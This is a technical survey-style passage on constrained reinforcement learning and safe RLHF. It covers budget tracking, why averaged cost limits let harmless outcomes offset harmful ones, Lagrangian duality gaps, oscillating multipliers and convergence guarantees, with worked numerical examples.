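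Checking each state in isolation isn't enough, because an agent may be in an allowed state from which it can no longer avoid a forbidden one. A car that travels at 20 meters per second and brakes at 5 meters per second squared needs 40 meters to stop, so if it is 30 meters from a wall, it will hit it. A reachability constraint also excludes such states. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) uses the viability kernel, the set of states from which some policy can avoid failure at all times with probability one. A safe policy must keep the agent inside this set.

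For finite problems with deterministic dynamics, Massiani and colleagues build on an earlier result that a large enough finite penalty for failure can replace the constraint. An optimal policy for the penalized problem is then also optimal for the constrained one. The required penalty depends on the discount factor. If a shortcut earns 1 extra point now and makes failure unavoidable 500 steps later, then with a discount factor of 0.99 the penalty must exceed about 152 to make the shortcut unattractive. Penalizing the agent as soon as it leaves the viability kernel allows a smaller penalty, but the designer must know where the kernel ends. The equivalence fails if the objective rewards random behavior, as it does in some common training algorithms. No finite penalty then reproduces the constrained policy exactly, though above a finite threshold the most likely action in each state is the same.

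### Tracking the remaining budget

An ordinary CMDP policy chooses its actions from the current state, which need not include the harm it has already done. A delivery robot with a budget of 25 might reach the same junction with an accumulated cost of 5 on one run and 22 on another. A shortcut that adds 10 would keep the first run within budget but put the second over it. If the state doesn't include accumulated cost, the policy must take the shortcut with the same probability on both runs.

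Sootla and colleagues add the remaining budget z to the state. It starts at the full budget, and after each step with safety cost l it becomes

z′ = (z − l) / γ,

where γ is the discount factor for safety costs. If z falls below zero, a large fixed cost n replaces the ordinary task cost from then on. The result is an MDP without a separate constraint, to which any standard training algorithm applies. With γ = 1 the budget only shrinks. With γ = 0.99 an unspent budget grows by about 1 percent per step, and a budget of 25 becomes roughly 3,800 after 500 steps, which is the discounting problem in another form. Sootla and colleagues set γ to 1 for their method in all their experiments.

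If n is infinite and the best policy has a finite expected cost, that policy is optimal among those that stay within the budget with probability one. Training needs a finite n, however, and an agent may then accept a small chance of overspending if the expected gain is large enough. The guarantee therefore holds only in the limit as n grows.

Sootla and colleagues trained policies with five random seeds and tested them on 100 runs. The first task was to swing up a pendulum with a safety budget of 30. When they combined the budget state with three standard algorithms (PPO, TRPO and SAC), every test run stayed within the budget. The Lagrangian versions of the same algorithms had runs that exceeded it, as did Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which builds an average-cost limit into each policy update.

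A limit on average cost can fail even when the environment itself has no randomness. On a double pendulum with a budget of 40, Lagrangian TRPO and CPO met the limit on average by favoring the task from some starting positions and safety from others. Costs varied widely, and some runs resembled those of a policy trained without any constraint. TRPO with the budget state performed best overall.

The results were more mixed in Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks whose states have dozens of dimensions. A few runs with the budget state exceeded the budget of 20, and a few others did badly enough at the task to lower average performance. Lagrangian TRPO and CPO performed the task better on average but regularly exceeded the budget. Sootla and colleagues also tried a constraint on the mean of the worst 1 percent of outcomes. That constraint failed on a robot-arm task and was competitive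 in Safety Gym, though it could still leave many runs over budget.

A hundred test runs without a violation don't prove that a policy is safe with probability one. A policy that violates its budget in about 3 percent of runs would still pass such a test about 5 percent of the time. The tests are still useful for comparing methods and variations of the same method. Without the budget state, the agent on the double pendulum left much of its budget unused and did worse at the task. Raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs with unusually high safety costs, but values of 10,000 and above increased it again, probably because such large values disrupt training.

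Because of the extra state, a policy trained on budgets drawn at random between 5 and 100 could also work with different budgets at test time, without retraining. However, the method adds one dimension to the state for each constraint, and Sootla and colleagues did not test it with several constraints. It also does not prevent violations during training.

### Average harm in language models

Developers often make the same replacement when training language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a reward model to predict which responses people prefer, then train the language model to produce responses with high reward. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) separated helpfulness from harm by training a second model, the cost model, on people's judgments of harmfulness. A positive cost marks a response as harmful, and a negative cost marks it as harmless.

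Dai and colleagues want every response to every prompt to have a cost of at most zero. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that every possible response is safe, so they instead limit the mean cost over prompts and responses. Adjusting a constant makes this limit stricter or looser.

Since costs can be negative, not even Markov's inequality applies. If 90 percent of a model's responses have a cost of +1 and the rest have a cost of −10, the mean cost is −0.1. The model meets a limit of zero even though nine out of ten of its responses are harmful.

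The scale of the cost model makes it easy for safe responses to offset harmful ones. In the formula that Dai and colleagues use, a cost of −5 means a 99.3 percent probability that a response is less harmful than a borderline one, and a cost of −10 means 99.995 percent. Moving a response from −5 to −10 therefore barely changes its safety, but it lowers the total cost by 5, which is enough to cancel a response at +5 that is almost certainly harmful.

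Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this effect "safety compensation." In one experiment, they started with a model whose mean cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training under that limit did not make it safer. Their alternative, RePO, replaces each cost C with max(C, 0) before averaging, so harmless responses count as zero and cannot offset harmful ones. If the average of these rectified costs is zero, every response is safe.

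Peng and colleagues compared the two methods on two small language models. They measured safety with a cost model and with GPT-4 as a judge, using a partly different set of prompts for GPT-4.

| Language model | Method | Mean cost | Safe according to cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
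| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

The Llama model trained with Safe RLHF has an average cost well below the limit of zero, yet 23 percent of its responses are unsafe according to the cost model. RePO reduces this to 8.5 percent. It doesn't reach zero because its penalty has an upper bound and training only approximates the ideal solution. These safety figures come from the same cost model that RePO used in training, so the GPT-4 results are a useful check. They confirm that RePO is safer, but also suggest that both methods leave many more unsafe responses than the cost model detects.

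A model's mean cost may be lower on training prompts than on new ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm that sets some prompts aside for a final test and returns "No Solution Found" if an upper confidence bound on the mean cost is too high. This controls the risk of releasing a model whose true mean cost exceeds the limit, but harmless responses can still offset harmful ones. Suppose costs on the test prompts average −0.5 with a standard deviation of 10. With 1,000 prompts, the 95 percent upper bound is about +0.02, so the model fails a limit of zero. With 4,000 prompts, the bound is about −0.24 and it passes. If its costs follow a normal distribution, 48 percent of its responses are harmful in either case.

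*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares whole distributions of costs. It sorts the costs of the trained model and of a reference model from lowest to highest and compares them position by position. The average improvement over all positions must reach a set amount, which was 10 in the experiments, and positions where the trained model is worse count as zero. A model could therefore pass if costs fell by 20 across the least harmful half of its responses but rose by 30 across the most harmful tenth. Giving weight only to the most harmful responses stops gains elsewhere from counting, but the guarantee of a lower tail cost also requires that the trained model be no worse at any position that carries weight.

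On a model with 3 billion parameters, the cost model used in training classified 97 percent of responses as safe with weight on the harmful tail only, 92 percent with equal weights, and 88 percent with the weight concentrated around a single position. The figure for Safe RLHF was 93 percent. The tail-weighted model was less helpful than the Safe RLHF model according to the reward model. On HarmBench, a separate set of prompts meant to elicit harmful answers, GPT-4o-mini judged the tail-weighted model less harmful than Safe RLHF in 28.6 percent of comparisons and more harmful in 24.9 percent. That difference is smaller than the variation between the three training runs.

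Developers can also enforce a safety budget while the language model writes. In *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) adapt the Sauté method by treating each token (a word or part of a word) as an action and tracking the remaining budget through the response. They assume that costs are nonnegative, so harmless text cannot refill the budget. The language model's weights stay fixed, while a search algorithm compares possible continuations. In theory, an optimal policy is safe with probability one, if one exists with finite expected cost. In experiments, 100 percent of responses were safe for Beaver-7B-v3, which already had safety training, and 91.04 percent for Alpaca-7B, which did not. The shortfall shows how much safety depends on finding the optimal policy. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*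 (2026) also works with a frozen model, but it trades reward against cost during generation.

### Where an average is the right limit

Limits on averages are useful partly because they keep a finite CMDP solvable by linear programming, while stricter constraints can be much harder to handle. Chow and colleagues also argue that in applications such as robot motion planning, resource allocation and finance, it is more natural to define safety over a whole trajectory than over single state-action pairs. Replacing a cumulative limit with a rule for each step can exclude many good policies. Sootla and colleagues acknowledge that requiring safety with probability one is too restrictive for some applications, and in Haviv's example this requirement rules out every policy.

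Sometimes only the total cost matters. For example, a company may have a yearly allowance for energy, emissions or minor repairs and not mind which robot uses it. Suppose it runs 10,000 independent episodes under the policy that costs 100 in one episode out of five. The standard deviation is 40 for a single episode but only 0.4 for the average over all of them, which has a mean of 20. The company can therefore be practically certain that the average will stay below 25 per episode.

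This reasoning assumes that costs add up and that a saving in one place makes up for a loss in another. That is true of repair bills but not of injuries or dangerous answers from a language model, since an exceptionally harmless answer to one user does nothing for another who receives a dangerous one. The reasoning also assumes that the episodes are independent. If one software fault affects the whole fleet with probability 1/5 and costs 100 in every episode, the expected cost is still 20, but the company's actual average is either 0 or 100.

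## Why a zero duality gap does not deliver a safe policy

A zero duality gap means that the best Lagrangian bound equals the highest reward any safe policy can earn, but it does not provide the policy a robot needs. Training a policy to maximize the Lagrangian with the multipliers fixed at their optimal values may produce an unsafe policy, even if the training works perfectly.

### One safe policy among many maximizers

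Let λ* be the optimal multipliers and π* an optimal safe policy. Because π* is safe, L(π*, λ*) is at least V₀(π*). By strong duality, L(π, λ*) is at most V₀(π*) for every policy π. So π* is one of the policies that maximize L(π, λ*).

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues point out in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that the converse fails because other maximizers may be unsafe. In the one-state example, always taking the risky action was one such unsafe maximizer.

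Such ties between policies are common. With fixed multipliers, the Lagrangian is the objective of an ordinary MDP, which always has a deterministic optimal policy, while a CMDP often has only randomized ones. In that case the set of maximizers contains π* and at least one deterministic policy, which must either break a limit or get less reward than π*. A solver that looks for deterministic policies will return one of these deterministic maximizers.

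To solve the constrained problem, a maximizer of the Lagrangian must meet every requirement, and it must meet those with positive multipliers exactly. The added terms in the Lagrangian are then zero, so the maximizer's reward equals the constrained optimum. But finding such a maximizer can be as hard as solving the original problem.

*Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that fixing the optimal multiplier reduces a CMDP to an ordinary MDP. The belief persists in, for example, *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez et al., 2025), which describes the two problems as equivalent once the optimal multiplier is known.

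### A robot that monitors two regions

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues illustrate the problem with a robot that moves between three places, R₀, R₁ and R₂. From R₀ it must go to R₁ or R₂. From R₁ or R₂ it can stay or return to R₀. It must spend at least 1/3 of its time in each of R₁ and R₂, and as much of the rest as possible in R₀.

The three shares add up to 1, so R₀ can get at most 1/3. The robot achieves this by choosing each of its two available moves with probability 1/2 everywhere, so that it spends a third of its time in each place.

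The Lagrangian is

V₀ + λ₁(V₁ − 1/3) + λ₂(V₂ − 1/3),

where Vᵢ is the long-run share of time in Rᵢ. In effect, the robot earns 1 per step in R₀, λ₁ in R₁ and λ₂ in R₂. The table lists the stationary policies that maximize this sum. Swapping R₁ and R₂ gives the remaining cases.

| Multipliers | Maximizing policies | Time in R₀ | Time in R₁ | Time in R₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ₂ < λ₁ < 1 | Alternate between R₀ and R₁ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
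| λ₁ = λ₂ < 1 | Return to R₀ after every step elsewhere | 1/2 | 1/2 in total with R₂ | 1/2 in total with R₁ |
| λ₁ = 1, λ₂ < 1 | Avoid R₂ | up to 1/2 | at least 1/2 | 0 |
| λ₁ > 1, λ₁ > λ₂ | Stay in R₁ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| λ₁ = λ₂ > 1 | Settle in R₁ or R₂ | 0 | 1 or 0 | 0 or 1 |
| λ₁ = λ₂ = 1 | Any policy | any | any | any |

In the first four rows, every maximizer breaks at least one requirement. In the second row, for example, R₁ and R₂ together get half the time, so at least one of them gets no more than 1/4.

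The fifth row has a loophole, which Calvo-Fullana and colleagues do not discuss. If the robot tosses a coin to decide where to settle, it spends half its time in each region on average across runs, which meets both requirements. But in every run it neglects one region completely, and its long-run share of time in R₀ is zero.

At the optimal multipliers (1, 1), the weighted reward is the same everywhere, so the Lagrangian is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3 for every policy. This equals the true optimum, so the duality gap is zero. But every policy then maximizes the Lagrangian, including one that keeps the robot in R₁ forever.

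### Switching between unsafe policies

In practice, nobody knows the optimal multipliers in advance, so algorithms adjust them. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues divide time into epochs. During each epoch the robot follows a policy that maximizes the Lagrangian for the current multipliers. Afterwards, each multiplier changes according to

λᵢ ← max(0, λᵢ − η × (share of the epoch spent in Rᵢ − 1/3)),

where η is a step size. A multiplier rises when the robot neglects its region and falls when the robot spends more time there than required.

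Suppose the epochs are long enough for each policy to reach its long-run shares, and ignore exact ties. While both multipliers are below 1, the robot alternates between R₀ and the region with the larger multiplier. The two regions with multipliers together get 1/2 of its time instead of the required 2/3, so the sum of the multipliers rises by η/6 per epoch. Once a multiplier exceeds 1, the robot spends the whole epoch in the region with the larger multiplier, and the sum falls by η/3.

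The sum can stay near 2 only if there are two alternating epochs for each epoch of staying put. The robot spends half of each alternating epoch in R₀, and these epochs make up two-thirds of the total, so its overall share of time in R₀ is exactly the optimal 1/3. Yet in every epoch, the robot leaves at least one region unvisited.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove in general that if Slater's condition holds, rewards are bounded, and each epoch gives an unbiased estimate of its policy's long-run averages, then the robot's path meets every requirement in the long run with probability one. Its expected reward is within ηB²/2 of the optimum, where B bounds how far any single reward can be from its requirement.

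The requirements hold in the long run because the updates add up past shortfalls in each multiplier. If a multiplier starts at 0, the average shortfall after K epochs is at most λᵢ/(ηK), which is 0.003 when η = 0.5, λᵢ = 1.5 and K = 1,000. Halving η halves the possible loss of reward but doubles this bound on the shortfall.

The result holds for the path as a whole, but not necessarily for the policy in use at any given moment. An engineer who stops the algorithm after epoch 1,000 and installs its current policy may get a robot that watches R₁ forever.

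In a simulation with 1,000 epochs of 10 steps and η = 0.5, the robot's probability of staying in R₁ was always 0 or 1. It switched at epoch 989, when λ₁ passed 1. The share of time in R₁ did not equal 1/3 in any of the 20 epochs plotted, although it averaged 1/3 over the whole run.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues also tested a primal-dual method, which takes one small step to improve the policy at each update instead of fully maximizing the Lagrangian. Such methods are popular because each update takes little computation. Over 400,000 epochs of 10 steps, with step sizes of 0.025 for the policy and 0.0025 for the multipliers, the same switching appeared, but the policy now lagged behind the multiplier. The multiplier passed 1 at about epoch 382,000, and the shortfall kept growing until the policy switched at about epoch 390,000, some 80,000 steps later.

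### Averaging the policies

Since the path is right on average, one remedy is to average the policies that produced it. As in the warehouse aisle example, the result depends on what is averaged. In the idealized version of the monitoring problem, the robot alternates between R₀ and R₁ in a third of the epochs and between R₀ and R₂ in another third. It stays in R₁ in a sixth of the epochs and in R₂ in the remaining sixth.

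Averaging action probabilities state by state gives an unsafe policy. Only one of the policies being averaged stays in R₁, so the averaged policy stays there with probability 1/6. The same holds for R₂. The averaged policy therefore spends 3/11 of its time in each region, about 27 percent, which is below the required third.

Averaging visit frequencies recovers the optimal policy. The robot is in R₁ and stays on 1/6 of all steps, and is in R₁ and leaves on another 1/6. Dividing each by the total for R₁, 1/3, gives each move a probability of 1/2.

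For a large neural network, nobody can tabulate these frequencies, and averaging the network's parameters does not average its policies. The usual substitute is a mixture policy, which stores every policy from training and draws one at random for each run. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) object in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that this takes a lot of memory and guarantees safety only on average over the draw. Any single policy may violate the constraint badly. For example, a robot that draws "stay in R₁" neglects R₂ for the entire run.

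### Keeping the multipliers at run time

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose making the multipliers part of the state. During training, the algorithm samples many combinations of state and multipliers, and the agent learns a policy that maximizes the Lagrangian for each. The multipliers adapt only after deployment, when they start at 0 and follow the update rule, and the trained policy responds as they change. This avoids the delay in the primal-dual simulation because the agent has already learned what to do when a multiplier passes 1.

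They tested the method on a robot in a 10-by-10 square with four regions, where it had to spend at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 percent of its time. They trained the policy for a million iterations with runs of 20 steps, then ran it 100 times for 200,000 steps each, updating the multipliers after every step with η = 0.01. All 100 runs met all four requirements. The objective was zero everywhere, so the test shows that the method can meet constraints but not how much reward the method gives up.

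The multipliers record past shortfalls, much as the remaining budget in the Sauté method records past harm. But a budget makes an agent more careful before it runs out, while a multiplier rises only after the agent has fallen short. The method also needs to measure every constraint during deployment. Both conditions are acceptable for a patrol schedule, where the robot can make up for missed time, but if the constraint counts injuries, the robot becomes more careful only after it has injured people.

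### Making the last policy converge

Other researchers change the objective so that the policies settle down. The aim is last-iterate convergence, which means that the final policy is itself nearly optimal and nearly safe. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* adds a regularization term to the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) + τ(H(π) + λ²/2).

Here H(π) is the policy's entropy, which measures how random its actions are, and τ is a small positive number. The entropy bonus breaks ties, so each multiplier has exactly one maximizing policy, and the squared term damps the multiplier's swings.

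The one-state example shows what this does. Without regularization, the best policy jumps from always risky to always safe as λ passes 1. With entropy, the best probability of the risky action is

p = 1 / (1 + exp((λ − 1)/τ)),

which falls smoothly as λ rises. For τ = 0.01, p is 0.73 at λ = 0.99, 0.5 at λ = 1, and 0.3 at about λ = 1.0085. A single multiplier now identifies the right policy, but an error of less than 0.01 in the multiplier raises the risky share from 0.3 to 0.5.

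The squared term introduces a small violation of its own. It pulls the multiplier down, so the multiplier stops changing when p = 0.3 + τλ, or about 0.31, slightly over the limit. A smaller τ reduces this violation but makes the policy even more sensitive to the multiplier, so the algorithm needs smaller steps and more of them. A designer can also remove the violation by tightening the constraint slightly.

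*Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* also offers an optimistic method, which needs no regularization. It takes a trial step to predict the next policy and multiplier, then takes the real step using the gradient at the predicted point. This counteracts their tendency to oscillate. The method converges very fast in theory, but the proof requires that every state be a possible starting state and that all optimal policies visit any given state equally often. Its speed also depends on a constant that could be very small for some problems.

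The table compares how many updates different methods need to bring both the loss of reward and the violation below ε, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. NPG-PD, the method in *Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods*, has a guarantee only for the average over all its policies, while the others have one for the last policy.

| Method | Order of updates | At ε = 0.01 | Setting |
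|---|---|---|---|
| NPG-PD (average only) | 1/ε² | 10⁴ | discounted |
| *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, regularized | 1/ε⁶ | 10¹² | discounted, one constraint |
| *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* | 1/ε¹⁰ | 10²⁰ | fixed number of steps, several constraints |
| Lu and colleagues, one policy update per multiplier update | 1/ε³·⁵ | 10⁷ | discounted, several constraints |

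Lu and colleagues also reach 1/ε² with a method that solves the regularized problem almost exactly before each change of multipliers. So a guarantee for the last policy need not require more updates, at least in order of magnitude, although the algorithm is more cumbersome.

These are worst-case bounds, and results in small experiments are much better. Lu and colleagues ran 1,000 updates on a two-action problem where the optimal policy takes the risky action 30 percent of the time, as in the one-state example. NPG-PD kept oscillating, while their regularized method, with τ = 0.01, settled close to the optimum. In a separate comparison from *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, the final NPG-PD policy violated the constraint. The regularized and optimistic methods both met it, and the regularized one earned slightly less reward.

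The evidence is weaker for large problems. Lu and colleagues tested their method on two grid tasks, with 21 and 25 states. Their theory also covers policies built from a fixed set of features, if those features can represent the relevant values very accurately, but it doesn't cover neural networks in general.

### When careful episodes pay for unsafe ones

An agent that learns in the real world can do harm during training, so the final policy is not the only one that matters. Researchers often measure safety during learning by adding up violations over K episodes. If πₖ is the policy in episode k and its expected cost should be at most 25, the simplest sum is

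Σ (cost of πₖ − 25).

When constraint violations are summed across episodes, a policy with an expected cost below the limit contributes a negative term, which can offset an unsafe policy's positive one. Suppose the limit is 25 and an algorithm alternates between policies with expected costs of 50 and 0. Over 1,000 episodes the violations sum to zero, although half of the policies have an expected cost of twice the limit. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) calls these offsets "error cancellations." This averaging across policies is in addition to the averaging within each policy's expected cost.

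A stronger measure counts only the positive parts:

Σ max(0, cost of πₖ − 25).

In the example this is 500 × 25 = 12,500. If the stronger sum grows more slowly than K, the share of episodes with a violation above any fixed size must shrink to zero, but the same slow growth in the weaker sum does not guarantee this.

Algorithms based on linear programming already had strong guarantees, with a sum of order √K. Lagrangian methods reached this rate later. Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023) achieved it in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, with a method that solves a computationally demanding planning problem in each round. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* then gave the first strong guarantee for an efficient primal-dual method, but only of order K^0.93. At that rate, halving the average violation takes about 20,000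 times as many episodes, compared with four times as many at √K. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024) proved √K bounds for a policy optimization method.

Newer work extends these bounds to contextual bandits, where an agent sees a situation, acts once, and moves on to an unrelated one. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) shows that a policy can earn more than the safe optimum only in rounds where it exceeds the budget, and that the extra reward is at most the optimal multiplier times the excess. A bound on positive violations therefore also limits the reward the agent can gain by exceeding the budget.

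Cancellation also matters in practice. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* compared methods on a random CMDP with five states, five actions and five steps per episode. The reward and the constraint conflicted, because otherwise an agent could easily satisfy both. The standard primal-dual method kept violating the constraint for as long as the simulation ran, even though it did better than the regularized method on the weaker measure. Changing the learning rate affected the frequency of its oscillations but not their size. Regularization damped the oscillations with hand-tuned settings, but with the settings from the proof, the benefit took many more episodes to appear.

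Even the stronger measure can miss violations, because it uses expected costs. The algorithm in *Model-Free, Regret-Optimal Best Policy Identification in Online CMDPs* (2023) cycles through several policies, some of which may be unsafe, and its original guarantee allows cancellation. To obtain a √K bound without cancellation, the paper has the agent draw one of these policies at random in each episode. The expected cost of the draw can be within the limit even if one of the policies is far over it, so the measure can show no violation even though the agent follows the unsafe policy about as often as before.

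No algorithm can guarantee safety in every episode if it starts with no knowledge of the environment. An agent that doesn't know which actions are harmful may have to try one to find out.

### Oscillation in deep reinforcement learning

With neural networks, the usual update raises the multiplier in proportion to the excess cost. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) compares this to integral control, in which a controller reacts to the accumulated error. The multiplier keeps rising as long as the cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as the cost returns to the limit. The penalty is then too high, so the agent becomes overcautious and the multiplier falls until the agent breaks the limit again.

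Stooke and colleagues add a term for the current excess and another for how fast the cost is rising, so the multiplier reacts sooner. This proportional-integral-derivative (PID) update reduced violations during training in Safety Gym. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) also estimates and offsets disturbances to the cost, and includes the standard and PID updates as special cases. Its tests are all in simulation.

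Using a separate multiplier for each state can make oscillation worse. Zhang and colleagues explain that a neural network that supplies the multipliers may generalize from a hazard to nearby safe states and penalize them too. A gradient step on the network's parameters also changes the multipliers by different amounts than the theory prescribes.

Spoor and colleagues measured how much the choice of multiplier matters. They trained agents on four simulated navigation tasks with a cost limit of 25, using many fixed multipliers and ten random seeds. For each task, they defined the best multiplier as the one at which the average cost crossed the limit. This multiplier differed between tasks, and larger values reduced reward. Standard automatic updates matched the performance of the best fixed multiplier on two tasks and exceeded it on the other two, which the researchers attribute to how changing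 the multiplier alters the course of training. But the automatic updates oscillated. PID updates could reduce the oscillation, though they needed careful tuning and did not consistently improve performance.

An average at the end of training can hide such swings in safety cost. OmniSafe's *Case Study*, part of the documentation for a safe reinforcement learning library, therefore tracks the largest violation during training and how often the cost stays below the limit. By these measures, the Lagrangian version of PPO often oscillates strongly.

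Spoor and colleagues raise the possibility of accepting the oscillation and deploying the best policy seen during training. This can work, but it favors policies whose measured cost was low by chance. Suppose 100 saved policies all have a true expected cost of 27, and the measurement errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. About 16 will appear to meet the limit of 25. Before deploying one, an engineer needs to measure its cost again on new episodes.

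## When the duality gap is not zero

The zero-gap theorem of Paternain and colleagues covers a single agent that knows how its environment behaves and may use any randomized policy. Many applications don't meet these conditions. A hospital may forbid randomized treatment, a neural network can represent only some policies, engineers may know a machine's behavior only within a range, and several robots may each have to decide alone. In each case, the best Lagrangian bound can be higher than the reward of the best safe policy.

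Under Slater's condition, the duality gap is the average reward an agent loses because it cannot, or may not, choose among its policies at random. Suppose it could draw one of its available policies at random before each run, with the requirements applying to the average over draws. The Lagrangian of such a mixture is the weighted average of its components' Lagrangians, so it can't exceed the largest of them. Allowing mixtures therefore leaves the dual problem unchanged. Mixtures also make the set of achievable reward and constraint values convex, so under Slater's condition the problem with mixtures has no duality gap. The dual value is thus the best average reward a mixture can earn while meeting the requirements. For the warehouse robot that chose between a fast and a slow route, the gap of 3 was the amount the coin toss added to its reward.

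### Policies without randomness

In medicine, the states might be patients' health conditions and the actions their possible treatments. Grand-Clément (2026) points out in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that under a randomized policy, a random number generator partly determines the treatment, which is hard to explain to practitioners. A designer may therefore insist on a deterministic policy.

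In the one-state example, an agent without randomization or memory must either always take the risky action or always take the safe one. Only the always-safe policy meets the limit of 0.3 on average cost, so the true optimum falls from 0.3 to 0. The dual value stays at 0.3 because at every multiplier one of these two policies already maximized the Lagrangian. The duality gap is therefore 0.3.

The same happens in every finite CMDP, because some deterministic policy always maximizes the Lagrangian for fixed multipliers. Ruling out randomization can therefore lower the true optimum but never the dual value, so an engineer cannot detect the loss from the dual value alone.

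Rounding the randomized solution up to a deterministic policy raises the risky action's share from 30 to 100 percent and gives an average cost of 1, more than three times the limit. Rounding down to zero gives up all the reward. Rounding to the nearest deterministic policy is not safe either, because with a limit of 0.6 that policy always takes the risky action and again has an average cost of 1.

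Larger problems need little randomization. A linear program that has an optimal solution also has one with no more positive variables than constraints. In a CMDP, each visited state has at least one positive variable and adds one flow constraint, so only the cost limits allow extra actions. With a single limit, some optimal policy randomizes in at most one state. But that state could be the junction where a robot chooses between a crowded aisle and a detour, and rounding there changes the whole run. Finding the best deterministic policy instead is NP-complete, as *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* notes, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time.

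### When the state supplies the randomness

Suppose the agent in the one-state example also sees a new sensor reading at each step, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The reading doesn't affect rewards or costs. The policy "take the risky action if the reading is below 0.3" is deterministic, but it takes the risky action 30 percent of the time and earns 0.3, so there is no longer a gap.

*Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* proves that the duality gap is zero for deterministic policies in discounted problems that meet two conditions. The problem must be non-atomic, meaning that no single state has a positive probability, either at the start or after any action, and some deterministic policy must meet the constraint with room to spare. In non-atomic problems, deterministic policies can achieve exactly the same combinations of reward and constraint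 values as randomized ones, and these combinations form a convex set. Non-atomicity is a mild condition for physical systems, where continuous noise such as Gaussian disturbances spreads the next state over a range.

With finitely many readings, the gap shrinks as their number grows. If the sensor has seven equally likely readings, the best safe policy takes the risky action on two of them and earns 2/7, or about 0.286, which leaves a gap of 0.014.

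This workaround may not satisfy someone who asked for a deterministic policy. A doctor who chose treatments by the third decimal of a blood test would be following a deterministic rule, but patients would find that rule no easier to accept than a coin toss. If the noise is small, the policy may also have to switch actions over tiny distances, which a smooth neural network does poorly. Nor does a zero gap make the policy easy to find, since the convergence proof in the same paper also assumes that a regularized measure of each action's long-term value is concave in the action.

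### Networks that only approximate a policy

A neural network may be able to randomize and still not represent the policy that the theorem requires. Paternain and colleagues measure this shortfall with a number ε. A class of policies is ε-universal if, for every policy π, it contains a policy π_θ such that in every state s

Σₐ |π(a | s) − π_θ(a | s)| ≤ ε.

For continuous actions, the sum becomes an integral.

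Small errors can add up, because an agent that acts differently also ends up in different states. Let Eₜ be the total difference between the two policies' state probabilities at step t. Both start from the same distribution, so E₀ = 0. Their state-action probabilities at step t differ by at most Eₜ + ε, where Eₜ comes from being in different states and ε from acting differently in the same state. Moving to the next state cannot increase this difference, so Eₜ₊₁ ≤ Eₜ + ε. It follows that Eₜ ≤ tε and that the state-action probabilities at step t differ by at most (t + 1)ε. The total difference between the occupancy measures is therefore at most

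(1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ (t + 1) ε = ε / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, the error in each state can grow a hundredfold. Suppose a robot on a ledge should stand still forever, but the best policy its network can represent steps off with probability 0.005 at each step. Then ε = 0.01, and the bound allows the occupancy measures to differ by 1, out of a possible 2. The bound is not overly pessimistic, because the robot spends a third of its discounted time at the bottom and the actual difference is 0.67.

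To turn this into a bound on reward, it helps to measure all values as discounted averages per step, which means multiplying them by 1 − γ. If no reward at a single step is larger than B in absolute value, the approximation changes each value by at most Bε/(1 − γ). Let P* be the optimum over all policies and D_θ the dual value for the network's policies. Then

P* − (1 + Σ λᵢ) Bε / (1 − γ) ≤ D_θ ≤ P*,

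where the λᵢ are the optimal multipliers after every requirement has become stricter by Bε/(1 − γ).

The lower bound accounts for two losses in reward. The stricter requirements lower the best achievable reward by up to (Σ λᵢ) Bε/(1 − γ). The network can approximate the best policy under those requirements closely enough to meet the original ones, losing up to another Bε/(1 − γ). The network's best safe policy therefore satisfies the same lower bound, so the duality gap within the network's policy class is at most (1 + Σ λᵢ) Bε/(1 − γ).

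Paternain and colleagues state their bound for ordinary discounted sums, but the bound needs another factor of 1/(1 − γ) to hold for them. If the robot on the ledge earns 1 per step until it falls, the optimal sum is 100 and its network earns about 67. The loss is about 33, but the published formula would limit it to 1.

The bound also requires some policy to satisfy every constraint with a margin. With B = 1, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, that margin must be at least 0.1 per step, and if it is only slightly larger, the multipliers can be very large. An absolute prohibition leaves no margin, so the bound gives no information.

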